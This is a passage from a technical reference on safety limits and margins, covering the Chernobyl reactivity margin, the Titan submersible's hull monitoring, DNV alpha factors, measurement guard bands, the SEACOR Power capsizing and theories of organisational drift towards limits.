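The bridge had a mechanical inclinometer that indicated roll but not pitch. The MAIB recommended that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and its Norwegian counterpart propose an IMO rule requiring all ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above to record data from electronic inclinometers. MAIB's shorter summary, *Loss of propulsion in heavy weather* (2026), describes this as a proposal to require ships to carry electronic inclinometers.

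The MAIB thought live readings might have helped the officers judge the danger to the people on board. This seems right for falls, since a roll of 10° to 13° was enough to tip over the chair of the passenger who died. But an inclinometer could have falsely reassured the officers about the propulsion, because it would have shown at most 13° of roll and 4° of pitch, and the only published limits were 22.5° and 7.5°.

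The MAIB also recommended that the classification societies Lloyd's Register and DNV propose a rule requiring shipbuilders to show, by modelling, that a ship can operate at all the required angles without losing propulsion. Meyer Werft has since produced a new poster and a software tool that include propeller exposure in waves of up to 10.5 m, and the operators have introduced weather limits. Officers still cannot measure how close a propeller is to the surface, but they can estimate the height and direction of the waves and look up the risk.

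The manuals were also inadequate. Siemens Energy's manual stated that a pod would turn sideways after a leak alarm only if someone pressed the stop button, but an overspeed shutdown had the same effect. None of its 20 manuals explained how to manage the propulsion in heavy weather. The MAIB recommended changing the industry's guidance so that crews can use manuals to operate a ship safely in all conditions, and asked Siemens Energy to advise other owners of these pods.

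The leak sensors were so low in the pods that only about 100 ml of oil and fresh water in each was enough to set them off. When the first alarm sounded, the engineer on watch told the bridge that it was not a concern. There was no serious leak, but he did not know how the alarm would affect the pod if the motor stopped. Siemens Energy has since moved the sensors to a better position and changed the software so that the crew can prevent the pods from turning sideways.

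The cruise company, Saga, accepted the report but disagreed with some of its conclusions, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Finds Fault in Planning and Medical Care on Cruise Ship* (2026).

### Chernobyl: a value that took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate

The operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a numerical limit on a quantity that a computer calculated. The reactor was destroyed on 26 April 1986 during a test of one of its turbine generators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, corrects the group's first report, which had relied on Soviet statements that blamed the operators for breaking rules.

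The limit applied to the operating reactivity margin. Reactivity describes how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow or die away, and control rods reduce it by absorbing neutrons. The margin is

ORM = Δρ / ρ₁

where Δρ is the reactivity that would be added by withdrawing all the rods, and ρ₁ is the reactivity that one standard rod controls. At a margin of 15, the rods in the core are absorbing as much as 15 standard rods would. A low margin means that most of the rods are already out.

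Anatoly Dyatlov, then the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, described the rules in NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal. The margin was normally 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down.

The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 m from the control desk. It collected data from about 4,000 points, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. Its designers meant it to help operators keep the power evenly distributed in steady operation, when a slightly old value is usually good enough. This is probably why the margin was not shown on a convenient display or connected to the automatic shutdown system, which has to react within seconds.

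By 01:00 on 26 April, the margin was below 15 rods. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was building up in the core, and the operators had withdrawn rods to compensate. NEI Magazine reports that analysts later calculated a margin of eight rods at 01:22:30. The reactor exploded less than two minutes after that. A calculation started at 01:22:30 would have finished at 01:32:30 at the earliest, and the computer had become unreliable during the test. The IAEA group thought the operator probably knew that the margin was falling but did not know its value.

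The delay is only part of the explanation. Soviet investigators concluded that the margin had also been below the minimum for several hours on 25 April, long enough for the computer to complete many calculations.

### What the operators thought the margin was for

The core was 7 m high and almost 12 m across, so the chain reaction in one part had little influence on distant parts. Dyatlov wrote that staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the limit was meant to ensure they had enough rods to control the distribution of power. He had an interest in defending the staff, but the IAEA group also concluded that they understood the limit this way.

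The operators did not know that a low margin was dangerous for two other reasons:

- It made the reactor more sensitive to steam. With few rods in the core, more steam could increase the power, which in turn produced more steam. The design documents stated that steam had the opposite effect.
- It made an emergency shutdown less effective, and possibly harmful. Fully withdrawn rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Below the absorbing part of each rod was a length of graphite, with water beneath it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reactivity there increased at first.

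The effect of the graphite was discovered at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designers told other plants they would restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but never did.

Even a margin of 15 rods was not a validated safety threshold. According to the IAEA group, the absorbing ends of the rods also had to be far enough into the core to slow the reaction as soon as they moved, but the staff believed that the reactor was safe at any margin above 15, however the rods were arranged.

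A live display would have shown a margin of eight against a minimum of 15. This might have persuaded the operators to stop, but if they thought the limit concerned power distribution, they might have accepted a low value for a few minutes to finish the test. By then, shutting down was itself dangerous. The IAEA group thought the emergency insertion of the rods may well have been the decisive factor in the explosion. An automatic shutdown would therefore have had to act much earlier, while enough rods were still partly in the core.

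The operators also could not measure how power was distributed between the top and bottom of the core. At low power, the detectors inside the core were switched off, and the ones outside it that the operators depended on were all at mid-height. Just before the accident, the two halves of the core were running almost independently.

### Titan: what the sensors recorded

The submersible Titan had more direct measurements of its condition. It imploded on 18 June 2023 at a depth of about 3,360 m, on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The US company OceanGate had built the hull from a carbon-fibre cylinder about 13 cm thick, with a titanium dome at each end.

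Every limit so far has had the form g(x) ≤ L, and the hard part was usually finding g, the quantity that does the harm. On Titan, g was the water pressure, which follows directly from the depth. The unknown was L, the pressure the hull could still withstand, which decreased as the hull was damaged.

NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) explains how OceanGate tried to monitor the hull's condition. The hull was too thick for ultrasound inspection to be practical, and its coverings hid the outer surface. The company relied instead on eight acoustic sensors, which detected the sound of tiny cracks forming, and 16 strain gauges, which measured how much the hull deformed under pressure.

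Each sound above a set level counted as a hit. The pilot received a yellow warning at 30 hits and a red warning at 50. The red warning meant aborting the dive. The count restarted on each dive and excluded hits at the surface.

On 15 July 2022, at the end of dive 80, people in the submersible Titan and on a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some strain readings. The people on board were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. OceanGate's chief executive looked at the data and decided to continue, and Titan made three more deep dives that month.

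The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated (delamination). It plotted strain against depth, a standard way to examine how a material responds to a load. Up to dive 80, strain increased in a straight line with depth. From dive 81, the plots for some gauges curved over roughly the first 500 m, then ran straight as before.

OceanGate had the same data but plotted strain and depth against time, which made dives difficult to compare. The US Coast Guard also found that the company should have analysed and acted on the data from dive 80, according to *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable*, an article about its 2025 report.

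### Why the readings could not show the remaining strength

OceanGate built the hull's wall by gluing together five layers, each about an inch thick. In the wreck, investigators found that the glue had failed between the first and second layers, and that the wall had also separated between the third and fourth. The NTSB concluded that the hull probably failed by local buckling, in which part of the wall suddenly bends out of shape.

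Strain gauges can miss the loss of strength because a wall's resistance to being evenly squeezed is proportional to its thickness, while its resistance to bending is proportional to the cube of its thickness. If layers separate and can slide freely, each group of layers bends on its own.

| Condition of the wall | Resistance to even squeezing | Resistance to bending |
|---|---|---|
| All five layers joined | 100% | 5³ / 125 = 100% |
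| Split into 1 + 4 layers | 100% | (1³ + 4³) / 125 = 52% |
| Split into 1 + 2 + 2 layers | 100% | (1³ + 2³ + 2³) / 125 = 14% |

The real loss was probably smaller, because the layers were still held at the ends and may not have separated all the way round. The NTSB also could not determine how far the second split had spread before the implosion. But the table shows how a hull can deform normally at depth and still have lost much of its resistance to buckling. This fits the NTSB's explanation that the separated layers responded differently in shallow water, then behaved much like an intact hull under higher pressure.

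The strain readings after dive 80 therefore indicated damage but did not measure how much strength was left. Titan reached the Titanic twice more with the same curve in its readings. The NTSB concluded that Titan must have been damaged further after dive 82, but could not determine how. It had spent part of the winter outdoors in freezing temperatures, and in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles on a floating platform, whereas earlier expeditions had carried it on deck.

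The monitoring system worked only during dives, so it recorded nothing during storage or towing. The four dives in 2023 before the final one went no deeper than 10 m, where the water pressure on the hull is about 0.3% of that at the wreck. The data from the final dive were lost in the implosion.

The acoustic warnings had a different problem. OceanGate had based the warning levels of 30 and 50 hits on its first full-size hull, which had cracked, and on smaller models. None of these had the final hull's glued layers, so nobody knew what sounds the final hull would make before it failed. The company expected it to get noisier gradually, as the others had. The sensors detected sounds on the dives after dive 80, but never enough to trigger a warning.

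Even a correct warning would have had to come early, because Titan rose at only roughly 26 m per minute. At that rate, returning from the wreck took about 2.5 hours, and reducing the pressure by a tenth took about 15 minutes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate had never tested whether the acoustic system would consistently give enough warning, and that the system did not work as intended on the last dive.

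### The tests that could have set a limit

OceanGate had good reason not to trust its calculations, because its test models had failed at much shallower depths than predicted.

| Hull or model | Predicted failure depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First design, one-third-scale model | 13,200 m | imploded at about 4,200 m |
| First design, full size | 13,200 m | cracked after 13 dives deeper than 100 m |
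| Second design, first one-third-scale model | 7,500 m | imploded at 2,800 m |
| Second design, second one-third-scale model | 7,500 m | test stopped at 2,500 m, when failure was imminent |
| Second design, full size, with glued layers | 7,500 m | passed a test at 4,200 m, imploded at about 3,360 m on dive 88 |

The company blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre for the failure of the second design's models. It switched to building the hull in separately cured layers to reduce the wrinkles, but never tested a model made this way. The NTSB later examined pieces cut from the ends of the final hull and found wrinkles, pores and gaps in the glue.

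The 4,200 m test showed that the hull could withstand a pressure 9% higher than at the wreck. The strength of the forward titanium dome limited how deep OceanGate could test. The test did not show at what depth the hull would fail or how many dives it would survive.

To set a limit, OceanGate would have needed a programme along these lines, which follows from the NTSB's criticisms:

1. Build several models with the same materials and the same glued layers, and increase the pressure until they fail. This gives the strength of the design, how much it varies and how it fails.
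2. Take other models to working pressure and back repeatedly until they fail, to find out how many dives a hull can survive.
3. Record strain and sound throughout, to see which readings come before failure and how long before.
4. Repeat some tests on models that have been frozen, shaken or deliberately damaged.

The company could then have set a maximum number of dives and a reading at which to retire the hull, with a margin for variation between hulls. If the readings had varied too much to predict failure, the company would have learned that it could not rely on the warning system.

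The tests would also have had to cover the joints, because a model of the cylinder alone might have missed a weakness there. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the Coast Guard considered two probable failure points, an adhesive joint at the forward end and the carbon fibre near it. The Canadian investigators thought the cylinder had probably failed progressively as damage built up with each dive.

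### Whether more instruments would have helped

After dive 80, OceanGate already had enough data to see that Titan's hull had changed, and the NTSB concluded that the company should have taken Titan out of service immediately. More instruments could have filled some gaps. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives with complete data, and a system that also ran during storage and towing might have recorded the later damage. But more sensors would also have given OceanGate more readings that it did not know how to interpret. Monitors for AI systems can also produce readings that people do not know how to interpret.

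A company without a validated threshold can still have a rule to stop after any unexplained change, which doesn't require anyone to know how much strength is left. The rule leads to false alarms, since a loud bang could have been the hull shifting in its frame, and a company short of money has a reason to accept the harmless explanation. OceanGate had done something similar in 2019, when an employee found a crack in the first hull. The company stopped diving, sent the hull for testing and then scrapped it.

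OceanGate could also have repeated the 2021 pressure test, with nobody inside, before the 2023 season. A hull too weak to reach the Titanic would probably have failed in the test tank. A pass would have been harder to interpret, because the test itself might have damaged the hull further, and so might the tow to the wreck afterwards.

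## Keeping a margin when the forecast or measurement is uncertain

Crews often have a forecast or measurement to compare with a limit, but it may be wrong. Waves can be half a metre higher than forecast, and a crane's scale can be off by several tonnes. Crews usually allow for this by stopping short of the limit by a margin that depends on how large the error could be. Offshore engineers and measurement scientists have both developed ways to calculate that margin. It works well against ordinary errors, but it would not have saved the liftboat SEACOR Power, which capsized off Louisiana in 2021.

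### The α factor in offshore work

The classification society DNV publishes a standard for lifting, towing and installing things at sea. Wang (2026), in *DNV-ST-N001*, a guide to the standard of that name, gives its rule for starting an operation as

OP_WF = α × OP_LIM

where OP_LIM is the worst sea state the operation can safely handle, OP_WF is the worst forecast in which it may start, and α is a factor below 1. The forecast has to stay below OP_WF for the whole reference period, which is the planned duration plus an allowance for delays.

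Suppose a lift is safe in a significant wave height of up to 2.0 m and α is 0.75. The crew may start only if the forecast is 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5 m or less throughout. If the forecast is 1.6 m they have to wait, although 1.6 m is well within what the lift can handle. The 0.5 m margin is for errors in the forecast. The 2.0 m limit should already allow for the occasional large wave, since the highest single wave is about 1.86 times the significant height, or about 3.7 m in a 2.0 m sea.

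The report on the Bourbon Dolphin in the Official Norwegian Reports reproduces the factors that DNV used at the time:

| Reference period | Limit of 1 to 2 m | Limit of 2 to 4 m | Limit above 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Under 24 hours | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Under 48 hours | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Under 72 hours | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The factor is lower for longer operations, because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and for small waves, because their height is harder to estimate. For wind, the factor was 0.8.

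The commission's example is a 20-hour operation with a limit of 2.5 m. It may start if the forecast is no higher than 2.5 × 0.71 = 1.8 m. This assumes that the 20 hours already include delays. If nobody had estimated the delays, planners normally doubled the duration, which here would give a reference period of 40 hours and lower the highest acceptable forecast to 1.6 m.

Newer factors are higher. *Alpha Factors Explained*, a help page for planning software that follows the DNV standard, lists 0.95 for a 2 m limit up to 12 hours ahead, 0.92 up to 24 hours and 0.90 up to 36 hours. *How Can I Decrease My Alpha Factor Margin?*, by the forecasting company DTN, uses 0.84 for a 2 m limit and an operation of less than 12 hours with no on-site monitoring of conditions.

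| Factor for a 2.0 m limit, under 12 hours | α | Highest acceptable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Older DNV rules | 0.68 | 1.36 m |
| DTN, no monitoring on site | 0.84 | 1.68 m |
| *Alpha Factors Explained* | 0.95 | 1.90 m |

Differences in forecast quality probably explain some of this spread. Wang notes that α rises with better forecasting and on-site wave monitoring, and DTN gives an example in which better forecasts raise it from 0.75 to 0.85. But the software page does not state what forecasting or monitoring its factors assume. A planner who used 0.95 where 0.84 applied would start in waves more than 20 cm too high and would still appear to be following the standard.

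DNV introduced the alpha factors for the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea, according to *Alpha factors for the calculation of forecasted operational limits for marine operations*, a thesis about the Barents Sea. The same factor may leave too little margin where weather stations are sparser or storms develop faster.

### Why a quick way out is worth a larger margin

According to the software page, if the crew can stop partway and make everything safe, the reference period only has to cover the time between two forecasts plus the time needed to stop, rather than the whole job.

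If a crew cannot interrupt a 60-hour installation with a 2.5 m limit, the older factor is 0.59 and the forecast must be below about 1.5 m for all 60 hours. If they get a new forecast every 12 hours and can make the site safe within 6 hours, the period is 18 hours, the factor is 0.71 and they can start in a forecast of up to 1.8 m. Beyond 72 hours, forecasts are too unreliable for this method, and engineers must design for the extremes of the season instead.

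All of this depends on the crew being able to stop within 6 hours. The Bourbon Dolphin's officers thought their emergency release would let the chain run out at once, but it did not. A planner who counts on a quick exit should have someone time it beforehand.

### Guard bands

Measurement scientists have a more general version of the same rule. The main reference is *JCGM 106* (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, an international body that writes guidance on measurement uncertainty. It deals with how to decide whether something meets a limit when the measurement could be wrong. One approach is to accept only if

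x̂ + k × u ≤ L

where x̂ is the measured value, L is the limit and u is the standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of the error. The multiplier k sets how cautious the rule is. The strip between L − k × u and L is the guard band.

If a crane has a limit of 100 tonnes, its scale has a standard uncertainty of 5 tonnes, and k is 1.64, the operator stops at 100 − 1.64 × 5 = 91.8 tonnes. The table shows the remaining risk when the scale reads exactly the stopping value, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution and the operator knows nothing else about the load.

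| k | Operator stops at | Chance that the true load is over 100 t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 t | 50% |
| 1 | 95.0 t | 16% |
| 1.64 | 91.8 t | 5% |
| 2.33 | 88.4 t | 1% |
| 3 | 85.0 t | 0.1% |

The first row describes an operator who treats the reading as exact. Even with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit on each lift, a crane that makes 20 lifts at a reading of 91.8 tonnes, with independent errors, has a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once. How large k should be depends on what happens when a load is over the limit. A value of 1.64 may be fine if the result is a worn cable, but it is much too low if the load could fall on someone.

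A guard band makes the operator refuse more safe loads. A load of 95 tonnes is within the limit, but with k at 1.64 the operator would refuse it about 74% of the time, compared with 16% without a guard band. However, the guard band also reduces the chance of accepting a load that really weighs 105 tonnes from 16% to 0.4%.

A better scale reduces both kinds of mistake. With a standard uncertainty of 2 tonnes, the operator can accept readings up to 96.7 tonnes at the same 5% risk, and would refuse the 95-tonne load only about a fifth of the time. An operator who finds a margin too restrictive should consider improving the measurement before reducing k.

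An α factor combines k and u in one number, as does the 15% that the FAA wanted airlines to add to landing distances. In the earlier example, an α of 0.75 left a margin of 0.5 m below a 2.0 m limit. The crew sees the same α whether the forecast's standard uncertainty is 0.3 m, which corresponds to k = 1.64, or 0.5 m, which corresponds to k = 1. In the second case, a crew that starts at the highest acceptable forecast has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit.

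### What the margin does to the risk

*Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices* (Kaasen and Ludvigsen, 2022) calculates how much difference an α factor makes for a drilling rig that uses dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls thrusters to hold the rig in place. In the paper's example, the rig must not move more than 10 m out of position, and the crew needs 12 hours to shut down the operation.

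They simulated 100 hours of the rig's motion for each combination of wave height and wave period. From this they estimated the chance that the rig would stay within 10 m for three hours, and multiplied the chances for the four three-hour intervals. They then repeated the calculation with higher waves, dividing each forecast height by its α factor of 0.83 or 0.84.

| | Hours 1–3 | Hours 4–6 | Hours 7–9 | Hours 10–12 | All 12 hours |
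|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave period | 7 s | 8 s | 12 s | 14 s | |
| Forecast height | 4 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | |
| Chance of staying within 10 m | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Height divided by α | 4.8 m | 4.8 m | 6.0 m | 7.1 m | |
| Chance of staying within 10 m | 81.8% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 75.8% |

If the operator requires a 99% chance of staying within the limit, the crew can continue under the plain forecast but must stop under the corrected one. Waves about 20% higher raise the chance of exceeding the limit from 0.8% to 24%. The real risk is probably between those figures, since the forecast may be accurate or even too high, but it is clearly well above 0.8%.

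Most of the extra risk comes in the first three hours, when the waves are low but have short periods. In 5 m waves, the rig has a 77% chance of staying within 10 m if the period is 7 seconds and a 99.99% chance if it is 12 seconds. An α factor corrects only the wave height. *Methodology for developing a response-based correction factor (alpha-factor) for allowable sea state*, a journal article, proposes a factor that also covers errors in the period.

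Kaasen and Ludvigsen also give a simpler rule that does not depend on the whole sequence of forecasts. For a 99% chance over 12 hours, every three-hour interval must have a chance of at least 99.75%. In the example, the full calculation would have let the operation continue on the plain forecast, but this rule would stop it because the first and last intervals fall just short.

Another simulation study covers a floating hotel connected by a telescopic gangway to a ship that produces oil. Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas (2026), in *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels*, calculated how often the gangway would stay within its limits. These are some of their results for waves with a 10-second period:

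| Significant wave height | Waves 15° off the ship's bow | Waves 30° off the ship's bow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 100% | 99% |
| 3.0 m | 100% | 65% |
| 3.5 m | 100% | 14% |
| 4.0 m | 95% | 1% |

If the forecast is 2.5 m and the waves are really 3.0 m, the chance of success barely changes when the waves come from 15° off the bow, but drops by a third at 30°. The ship rolls more at the wider angle, which moves the end of the gangway up and down. Gutsch and colleagues conclude that a single α factor is inadequate in such cases. They suggest separate forecasts for locally generated waves and swell, and eventually sets of forecasts that show how uncertain the weather is. They also think more research is needed to determine how much better these methods work.

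They warn that engineers can also lose a margin by summarising a simulation with the most probable maximum, which is the most likely value of the largest movement. For the distribution they use, the real maximum exceeds this value in about 63% of cases, so a gangway whose most probable maximum is right at the limit will go past the limit more often than not.

### Substitutes when the tool cannot do the calculation

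To keep a margin, the crew needs an estimate of the quantity being limited. When their tool does not calculate it, they need another way to estimate how close they are to the limit.

A specialist can do the calculation ashore for a range of conditions and give the crew a table of results, as Norway now requires for anchor handling. Every table relies on assumptions about the conditions it leaves out, and it is not always obvious which assumption is cautious. In simulations by Gutsch and colleagues, a stronger current in the same direction as the waves helped the drilling rig hold its position. In 6.5 m waves with a 9-second period, it raised the chance of success from 28% to 38%, because the steady push stopped the thrusters from constantly turning back and forth. A designer who adds such a current to be on the safe side therefore makes the table too optimistic. Gutsch and colleagues advise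 leaving the current out if its direction is unknown.

The crew can check GM by timing the ship's roll, because the roll period is roughly proportional to 1/√GM. This can reveal an error that the draught marks cannot. In the example at the start of this reference, the screen showed a GM of 0.8 m but the real value was 0.5 m. Each roll would then take √(0.8/0.5) = 1.26 times as long as expected, for example 19 seconds instead of 15, which an officer with a stopwatch can notice. The comparison is less reliable in a rough sea, where waves partly determine how the ship moves.

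A stand-in also has to be related to whatever causes the failure. On the simulated drilling rig, heavy thruster use was a reasonable warning, because the chance of success fell to 90% roughly when peak use reached 70% to 90% of capacity. On the floating hotel, peak use rarely went above 50%, even in waves where the gangway was almost certain to exceed its limits. An officer watching the thruster display there would see plenty of reserve power right up to the failure.

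An independent calculation, by a second program or an office ashore, can catch a programming error or a wrong setting, but not a wrong cargo weight if both calculations use the same list. For future systems, Gutsch and colleagues propose using a fast machine-learning model for the daily estimate and switching to a slower physical simulation when the forecast is outside the conditions it was trained on. The screen would show the crew which model produced the result. This would help with unfamiliar weather, but both models would still depend on someone entering the right draught and loading.

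The crew can first do the job in mild weather and compare the results with the prediction. How much they learn depends on what they record. In waves 30° off the bow, a gangway trial at 2.5 m would almost certainly succeed, but the crew would not learn from that success alone that the chance is only 14% at 3.5 m. They would learn more by also measuring how far the gangway extended. If it used most of its 3.3 m of travel in each direction, they would have a reason to stay in low waves. They could also use the measurements to check whether the simulation had predicted the movement correctly.

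### The IMO's operational guidance on stability

The IMO has begun to give crews tables of this kind for dangerous rolling. Its *Interim Guidelines on the Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria* (2020) cover five ways in which waves and wind can endanger an undamaged ship:

- parametric rolling
- loss of stability on a wave crest
- surf-riding, in which a wave from behind carries the ship along and can turn it sideways
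- excessive sideways accelerations
- rolling without power in wind and waves from the side

The guidelines start with simple, cautious checks. A ship that fails them goes on to more detailed ones and, if necessary, to a full simulation. If the ship is still vulnerable in a certain loading, the designer can change it or restrict how the crew uses it. These restrictions can limit the areas, routes or seasons, set a maximum wave height, or take the form of operational guidance, which lists the combinations of speed and heading to avoid in each sea state.

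Operational guidance gives the officer a decision without requiring a calculation. It also accounts for wave height, unlike the formulas in the APL England's tool. But the officer needs to know the height, period and direction of the waves, which are hard to judge at night or when two sets of waves cross. If the officer reads a 5 m sea as 4 m, the table's guidance will be for the smaller waves and may not be safe. A careful officer would also look up the next higher sea state and avoid whatever either entry forbids. The guidelines are interim and ships do not have to comply with them, so for now most crews have no such table.

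### SEACOR Power

A liftboat is a work vessel with long legs that it can lower to the seabed to raise its hull out of the water. The liftboat SEACOR Power left Port Fourchon, Louisiana, on 13 April 2021 with 19 people on board. It capsized that afternoon about 7 miles offshore, and six of them survived.

The company had emailed a forecast to the vessel that morning. *Rough weather likely to blame in deadly SEACOR Power capsizing*, a news article on the preliminary findings, reports that it predicted winds of 9 to 12 knots and 3-foot (0.9 m) seas. US Coast Guard's *Report of the Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Capsize* (2022) describes what happened next:

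- **14:10:** The vessel passed the harbour entrance and headed south at 3 knots.
- **14:57:** The National Weather Service issued a Special Marine Warning for severe thunderstorms and gusts of 34 knots or more. The crew did not receive it.
- **15:19:** A squall hit the vessel. The wind rose sharply for a few minutes, then dropped.
- **15:32:** A second squall brought winds above 80 knots, with gusts up to 99. The crew tried to lower the legs, but the vessel heeled to starboard and quickly capsized.

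NTSB's *Capsizing of Liftboat Seacor Power* concludes that the wind exceeded the vessel's operating limits and caused it to lose stability. The limits of the L/B Robert, another liftboat of the same operator, help show what a margin could have done. According to the NTSB, the Robert could be afloat in winds of up to 70 knots and waves of up to 8 feet (2.4 m). The SEACOR Power's limits may have been different, but this hardly affects the result.

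With a wind limit of 70 knots, the older α factor of 0.8 for wind would have let the crew leave port in a forecast of up to 56 knots, and the forecast was 12 knots. Even the lowest factor in the old table for waves, 0.51, would have allowed 36 knots. Keeping the vessel in port would have required an α below 12/70, or 0.17, which would also have ruled out sailing in any forecast above 12 knots. A wave limit would not have stopped the vessel either, because the waves were only 2 to 4 feet high when it capsized.

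No realistic percentage margin would have been enough, because the forecast was for an ordinary day and the wind that hit the vessel came from a line of severe weather. That line intensified and sped up towards the south at around 14:00, after the vessel had left the dock. An α factor covers the usual scatter around a forecast, but the wind in a thunderstorm can be seven or eight times the forecast value. A margin large enough for that would rule out nearly all work at sea.

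The NTSB considered the captain's decision to leave port reasonable. It was more critical of the operator, finding that the company's weather information was insufficient for decisions about the liftboat. The Weather Service was already tracking the line of severe weather that morning, before it moved over the New Orleans area around lunchtime. A forecast that mentioned this line might have kept the vessel in port, even if the most likely wind speed had still been 12 knots.

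### A warning as a trigger

The crew missed the 14:57 warning because a Coast Guard broadcasting station was out of service. If they had received it, they would have had 35 minutes before the second squall. Instead, they tried to lower the legs after the wind had hit.

However, the warning might not have persuaded them to stop. It was for gusts of 34 knots or more, far below 70 and also below 56, so a crew that compared the figure with its limit could have decided to continue. The Weather Service could not predict the wind speed at the surface, partly because the beams of nearby radars passed too high over the coastal waters.

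The NTSB recommended a rule that doesn't require anyone to estimate the wind. If a Special Marine Warning covers the planned route, the operator's liftboats should stay in port or lower their legs. The rule treats the warning as a sign that the normal forecast no longer applies. It will stop work for many storms that would have done no harm, but a liftboat can usually lower its legs where it is and wait, and that delay is minor compared with a capsizing.

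The rule depends on a warning arriving in time, so the NTSB also asked the Coast Guard to tell mariners when a broadcasting station is out of service. A crew that knows it cannot receive warnings can check the weather another way or stay in port. The NTSB asked the agencies that run the radars to lower their beams where this is safe.

The remaining protection is the vessel's own stability, which helps even when every forecast and warning fails. The NTSB wanted the rules to require greater stability for new liftboats of this type, which would raise the wind speed they can survive. But the NTSB thought that trim, speed, a turn to port, moving legs and shifting cargo may also have helped capsize the SEACOR Power, and a limit given only as a wind speed does not allow for any of these.

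### Errors that the margin was not made for

The L/B Robert had its own accident in November 2022, while standing on its legs. gCaptain reports that it probably met waves of up to 30 feet (9 m), higher than forecast. The wind and waves pushed so hard on the legs that the seabed under them deteriorated, and investigators believe it gave way under the port leg. A crew can compare wave heights with a limit, but it cannot directly measure how much load the seabed can still carry.

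The vessel's rules allowed for an inaccurate forecast with a margin in time instead of wave height. The vessel had to work within 12 hours of a harbour or a shallow area where it could raise itself out of the water, and it had to go there if the forecast conditions exceeded its limits. This margin works if the forecast worsens at least 12 hours before the weather does, so it suits a winter storm much better than a thunderstorm.

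The guard band formula assumes that a scale reads too high about as often as too low. If the scale always reads 10 tonnes low, it shows a true load of 101.8 tonnes as 91.8, and the operator accepts the load every time. Repeating the measurement does not help, because the error does not average out. The operator has to calibrate the scale against a known weight. Nobody had done a comparable check on winches such as the Bourbon Dolphin's, whose display may have been off by 150 tonnes.

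In the experience of Gutsch and colleagues, when predictions fail offshore, it is often because the vessel differs from the simulated one. Its loading may have changed, a thruster may be out of service, or the crew may be using a roll reduction tank that the simulation does not include. Lowering the wave limit by 20% may not cover such a difference, because the percentage was based on forecast errors. It is better to check these points against a list before the work starts and recalculate if any of them has changed.

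The captain of the Bayesian could not have set a limit 25% below the wind speed that could knock the yacht down, because no one had calculated that speed.

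## Why operators cross limits they cannot see, and what stops them

A margin works only as long as people keep to it, and organisations often give theirs up gradually. The people involved are usually competent and may have done the same thing many times without an accident. The best-known explanations of this come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan and the US Army officer Scott Snook.

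### How work drifts towards a limit

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as happening inside three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the first, staff have more work than they can cope with beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers stay clear of the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff stay clear of the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits move the work towards the safety boundary.

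Operators can cross a limit without deciding to take a risk. People vary how they work from day to day and tend to keep the variations that save time or money. Safety campaigns work against this tendency, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while someone keeps up the pressure.

Layers of protection can hide the movement. If one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody sees a difference. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. At different times, different people had made decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, lorry loads, berths and timetables. These decisions all contributed to the accident, but none of the people making them could see the whole situation.

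*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen described would be enough to cause it, but not how strong they are in a real company.

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook studied a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators found no culprit after almost two years. Snook's explanation is practical drift, in which people's practice slowly moves away from the written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which may cause no trouble until one group relies on another to follow the original rules.

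Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance is about how organisations judge warning signs. Engineers notice something unexpected, examine it and decide it is acceptable. If nothing bad follows, that decision becomes the standard for judging the next warning sign.

The theories overlap but lead to different remedies. An organisation with the problem Snook describes can find it by comparing what people do with the written procedures. If it has the problem Vaughan describes, it may see nothing wrong in that comparison, because it has changed the standard itself.

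### Why a limit that nobody can check is more exposed

A pilot who flies too fast can see it on the airspeed indicator, but an officer who sails with overloaded container stacks and no lashing calculation will probably have another uneventful voyage, which makes this way of loading seem safe.

Each safe voyage is some evidence of safety, but much less than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before its first fatal accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The table shows how likely 24 safe flights in a row would be at different levels of risk.

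| True chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
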